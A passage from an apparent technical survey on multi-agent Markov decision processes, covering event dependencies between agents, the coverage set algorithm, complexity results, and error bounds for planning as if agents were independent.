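A state-action pair may appear in only one dependency. Agent j's transition probabilities are Pⱼ(s′ⱼ | sⱼ, aⱼ, b), where b is 1 if the event has happened and 0 otherwise. The agent learns b only by taking the action. Allen and Zilberstein note that dependencies like these can express common structures in TAEMS, a task-description language that many practical systems use.

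We can add a dependency to the two-rover example. Rover 1's drive is fast with probability 0.5. After a fast drive, it can either do all of its private work, worth 5, or first open a gate for rover 2 and then do private work worth 4. After a slow drive, it has time only for its private work, worth 5.

Rover 2's drive to the gate is also fast with probability 0.5. If the drive is fast, the rover arrives in the morning and tries the gate at once. If the gate is open, it collects data worth 8 and finishes. Otherwise, it is still at the gate at noon. If the drive is slow, the rover arrives at noon. At noon, it has time to try the gate or go to a private site worth 3, but not both.

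Suppose rover 1 opens the gate whenever its drive is fast. At noon, rover 2's local state is "at the gate" in both of these cases:

| Rover 2's history | Chance that the gate is open | Expected reward for trying | Reward for leaving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow drive, has just arrived | 0.5 | 4 | 3 |
| Fast drive, found the gate closed in the morning | 0 | 0 | 3 |

Rover 2 should try the gate in the first case and leave in the second, so it must remember whether it has already tried. With this memory, the team earns 4.5 + 4.75 = 9.25. If rover 2 can use only its local state and the time, the best joint policy is worth 8.75. If rover 1 never opens the gate, the team earns at most 8.

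With two agents, each needs to remember only a limited amount about each dependency. An agent whose work enables the other's must remember when it finished that work, because this affects what the other has been able to do since. The dependent agent must remember when it last found that work unfinished and when it first found it finished. Neither agent needs the rest of its history, because once the completion times are known, the probability of a pair of histories again splits into one factor per agent.

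### Adapting the coverage set algorithm

Becker, Lesser and Zilberstein showed that the coverage set algorithm can also solve these problems. With one dependency, in which agent 1's event E affects agent 2, the global value is

GV(π₁, π₂) = V₁(π₁) + Σₜ P(E happens at t | π₁) · V₂(π₂ | E happens at t)

The sum runs over all time steps and includes a term for the case where E never happens. If we fix π₂, the sum is linear in the probabilities of the possible times. Each policy of agent 2 is therefore a line or plane, and the planner can search the corners of the upper surface as before. The planner must include the memory of past attempts in agent 2's local state when it solves that agent's MDP.

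In the gate example, rover 1 can open the gate only before the morning attempt, so one probability p is enough. Rover 2 has two policies in its coverage set. Leaving at noon in both cases is worth 3 + 2.5p, and leaving only after a failed attempt is worth 1.5 + 6.5p, so the second policy is better when p is above 0.375.

In the last stage, the planner adds the slope of rover 2's line to rover 1's reward each time rover 1 opens the gate. The slope is 2.5 for the first policy and 6.5 for the second. Opening the gate reduces rover 1's own reward by only 1, so rover 1 opens it in both cases. The two pairs of policies are worth 8.75 and 9.25, and the planner returns the second pair.

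The parameter space can be much larger than for a joint reward, which needs one probability per constraint. In a 15-step mission, an event can happen at any of 15 times or never, so one dependency has 16 possible outcomes, two have 256 and three have 4,096. According to Allen and Zilberstein, the published bound on the running time is exponential in the number of states and doubly exponential in the number of dependencies.

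Allen and Zilberstein prove that planning with such dependencies is NEXP-complete, even though each agent sees its own local state. Their modified tiling construction uses events to change the other agent's future rewards. For an n × n board, both the number of dependencies and the number of states grow in proportion to log n, so the result applies when there are about as many dependencies as states.

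They also state that the problem is in NP if the number of dependencies grows only logarithmically with the number of states |S|. In their proof sketch, they say that the coverage set algorithm takes time exponential in the number of dependencies, which would be polynomial in |S| in this case. That running time conflicts with the doubly exponential bound they report earlier in the paper.

Counting the entries in a policy supports part of the claim more firmly. If an agent's memory of each dependency can take c values, k dependencies multiply the size of its policy table by up to cᵏ. For c = 4 and k = log₂ |S|, the factor is at most |S|², so the table is short enough to serve as a certificate. But if the agent must remember the times of past attempts, c grows with the horizon, and the table can grow faster than any polynomial. With two agents and a fixed number of dependencies, the table is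 polynomial in size in either case, so that problem is in NP.

### When agents change each other's options

Two travellers share one rowboat for crossing a stream but otherwise act independently. If one takes it across, the other can no longer choose to row. Guo and Lesser studied such teams, in which each agent's transitions and rewards don't depend on the other agents, but its available actions depend on the joint state. A function Bᵢ(s) lists the actions available to agent i in joint state s, and the agent sees this list before it chooses.

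Guo and Lesser found that the problem is at least NP-hard. Allen and Zilberstein show that it is NEXP-complete by adding special actions to the tiling construction. Whether such an action is available depends on what the other agent has done, and the actions available to an agent determine its local reward. An agent can also learn from which actions are available. For example, a traveller who finds the boat gone knows that the other traveller has crossed, and may need to remember this later.

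The result requires policies that can use an agent's history, although Allen and Zilberstein describe a policy in this model as a mapping from local states to available actions. Policies based only on the current local state, the available actions and the time fit in short tables. With two agents, a planner can check the value of such policies quickly, so the problem restricted to them is in NP. But the planner may then miss the team's best policy, as it would in the gate example.

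### Seeing one's own state only partly

If the agents cannot affect each other but each gets only noisy information about its own state, an agent must in general use its whole observation history, as in a POMDP. In some cases, though, the noise may not change the optimum. In the original two-rover example, "always shared" is optimal and ignores the speed of the drive, so the team still earns 12 if neither rover can tell how fast it drove.

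Goldman and Zilberstein left open in 2004 whether planning for such teams is easier than NEXP. It is at least PSPACE-hard, because the team may consist of one agent with a difficult POMDP and others with nothing to do. For two agents with independent start states and a reward table over joint states and actions, it is also no harder than PSPACE. The argument uses occupancy measures:

1. Let x and y be the two agents' occupancy measures over their true local states, actions and time steps, even though the agents do not see those states. The agents' histories are independent, so the team's expected reward is r₁·x + r₂·y + xᵀRy, as in the bilinear program.
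2. A policy may need an entry for exponentially many histories, but x and y have only one number for each local state, action and time step. Each number has polynomially many digits, so an algorithm can guess both vectors and calculate the reward.
3. The algorithm must also check that some policy produces x. The vectors that policies can produce, including random mixtures of policies, form a convex set. A vector lies outside it exactly when, for some choice of rewards, it would earn more than the best policy.
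4. Finding the value of the best policy for given rewards is an ordinary POMDP problem, which needs only polynomial memory. The algorithm can try the relevant choices of rewards one after another and reuse the same memory. It then does the same for y.

Guessing does not let an algorithm solve more problems with polynomial memory, so the problem is in PSPACE and therefore PSPACE-complete. The same argument works for any fixed number of agents. Planning for such a team is in the same complexity class as planning for one agent that sees its state only partly. It is easier than the general team problem unless PSPACE = NEXP, which most theorists doubt but nobody has disproved.

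The argument fails if the agents observe a shared outside feature that changes at random, as in ND-POMDP models of sensor networks with moving targets. The agents' histories are then correlated, and the problem is NEXP-complete. The simplest version of the tiling construction has this form. The agents' actions don't affect the digits they see, so we can treat the digits as outside features of a team with independent transitions.

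### Planning as if the agents were independent

If agents affect each other only slightly, a planner can ignore the effect, solve the independent model and use the resulting policies in the real system. A simple bound limits the loss. Suppose that, for every joint state and action, the true distribution over next states is within ε of the independent model's in *total variation*. Total variation is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions assign to the same set of outcomes.

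We can then simulate a mission in both models side by side so that the two runs diverge with probability at most ε at each step. Over T steps, they diverge with probability at most Tε. Let G be the difference between the highest and lowest possible total reward. The value of any joint policy differs between the models by at most TεG, so the best policy for the independent model is worth at most 2TεG less in the real system than the real system's best policy.

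For T = 15, ε = 0.001 and G = 20, the loss is at most 0.6. The bound is useless for the rovers at the gate. An independent model could give the gate a 0.5 probability of being open, but whether it is open depends entirely on rover 1, so ε is 0.5.

Sahabandu, Niu and colleagues (2021), in *Scalable Planning in Multi-Agent MDPs*, prove a similar bound for teams that maximise their average reward over unlimited time. They call a team *δ-transition dependent* if changes in the other agents' states and actions can shift an agent's transition probabilities by at most δ in total variation. Their planner averages over the other agents' behaviour to get an independent model, then improves one agent's policy at a time. For m agents, the value of a joint policy differs between the two models by at most

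(R_max − R_min) · 2λmδ

R_max and R_min are the highest and lowest one-step rewards, and λ is larger when the effects of a disturbance last longer. The bound assumes that, under every policy, the long-run share of time spent in each joint state does not depend on the starting state.

In the patrol tests, a unit reached its chosen location with probability 0.9, or 0.81 if another unit chose the same one. The planner achieved at least 99.8% of the optimum for a fully informed team, in 8% to 31% of the computing time. In a task where robots obstructed each other, it achieved 91% to 100% of the optimum, but on the two smallest problems it took longer than solving the joint problem exactly.

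The acceptable coupling error shrinks quickly as a team gives more weight to the distant future. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) gives an example with a target accuracy of 0.01. With a discount factor of 0.9, a coupling error of one in 10,000 is just small enough. With a discount factor of 0.99, the same error misses the target by a factor of about 100, so it would have to fall to about one in a million.

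### Measuring how far agents push each other

Total variation measures how often other agents change an outcome, but not by how much. If traffic always shifts a vehicle by half a metre, the total variation may be 1, the largest possible value, even though the shift hardly matters. *A Separation Principle for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Pezzetti, Lanzetti and colleagues, 2026) proves a bound that uses distance instead.

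They consider a fleet of identical vehicles that must reach a set of targets, with an operator who sees every vehicle. The planner calculates the expected cost for one vehicle to reach each target alone. It then assigns targets to minimise the total of these costs, and each vehicle follows the best route for a vehicle on its own. Congestion violates this independent model, and the analysis assumes that:

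- for the same state, action and random disturbance, congestion moves a vehicle's next state by a distance of at most ε;
- congestion changes the expected average cost of a step by at most δ;
- moving a vehicle by one unit of distance changes its expected remaining cost by at most L;
- congestion does not change which actions are available.

The last assumption excludes hard limits, such as a road that closes when full or a rule that two vehicles may not occupy the same place. Under these assumptions, ignoring congestion for one step changes the calculated cost by at most δ + Lε.

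Adding up the steps bounds the extra cost of using the simplified plan in the real system, compared with the best fully informed policy:

Σₜ [2(δ + Lε) + LD]

The factor of 2 arises because congestion can make the chosen plan worse than predicted and the best plan better than predicted. The term LD remains even without congestion, because the planner calculates the cost of an assignment as if targets could not change after a random delay. D is the largest expected distance between two independent outcomes of the same action, so this term disappears if moves are deterministic.

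Suppose a mission has 20 steps, congestion changes each step's cost by at most 0.01 minutes and a vehicle's position by at most 0.02 blocks, and each block is worth at most two minutes. Congestion then adds at most 20 × 2 × (0.01 + 2 × 0.02) = 2 minutes per vehicle. If another vehicle had a small chance of causing a long detour, ε would be large and the bound useless, even if total variation were tiny.

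*Multi-agent Markov Entanglement* (Chen and Peng, 2025) considers teams whose reward is a sum of local rewards. It shows that the value of a given policy is a sum of local value functions, for every choice of local rewards, exactly when the transition matrix is a weighted combination of independent ones. The agents may still be correlated. For example, if a storm slows both rovers on some days, the transition matrix is an average of an independent "storm" matrix and an independent "fine" matrix, so the values still add up. For other matrices, the error from summing local values is at most proportional to the distance from the nearest such combination. The result covers evaluating a policy but not finding the best one, and the expected reward for joint work would still depend on the correlation.

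*Explicit Credit Assignment through Local Rewards and Dependence Graphs* (Le and Ta, 2026) bounds the error in learning when agents ignore weak links. The method adjusts each agent's policy along the gradient, the direction in which the team's reward rises fastest, and leaves out rewards the agent cannot yet have influenced. If omitting weak links changes the transition probabilities by at most ε, the error in the gradient is at most of order γεR_max / (1 − γ)², times a factor that depends on the policy. This limits the error in each update but not the value lost by the final policy. The agents can also learn which links matter, which improved results on a foraging benchmark but not on SMAClite, a simplified combat simulation.

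Distance can also make strong interactions manageable. DeWeese and Qu extend their analysis of agents with limited vision to teams whose members can affect each other's transitions when they are close together. Such a team is not transition-independent, but groups far enough apart remain independent for a number of steps.
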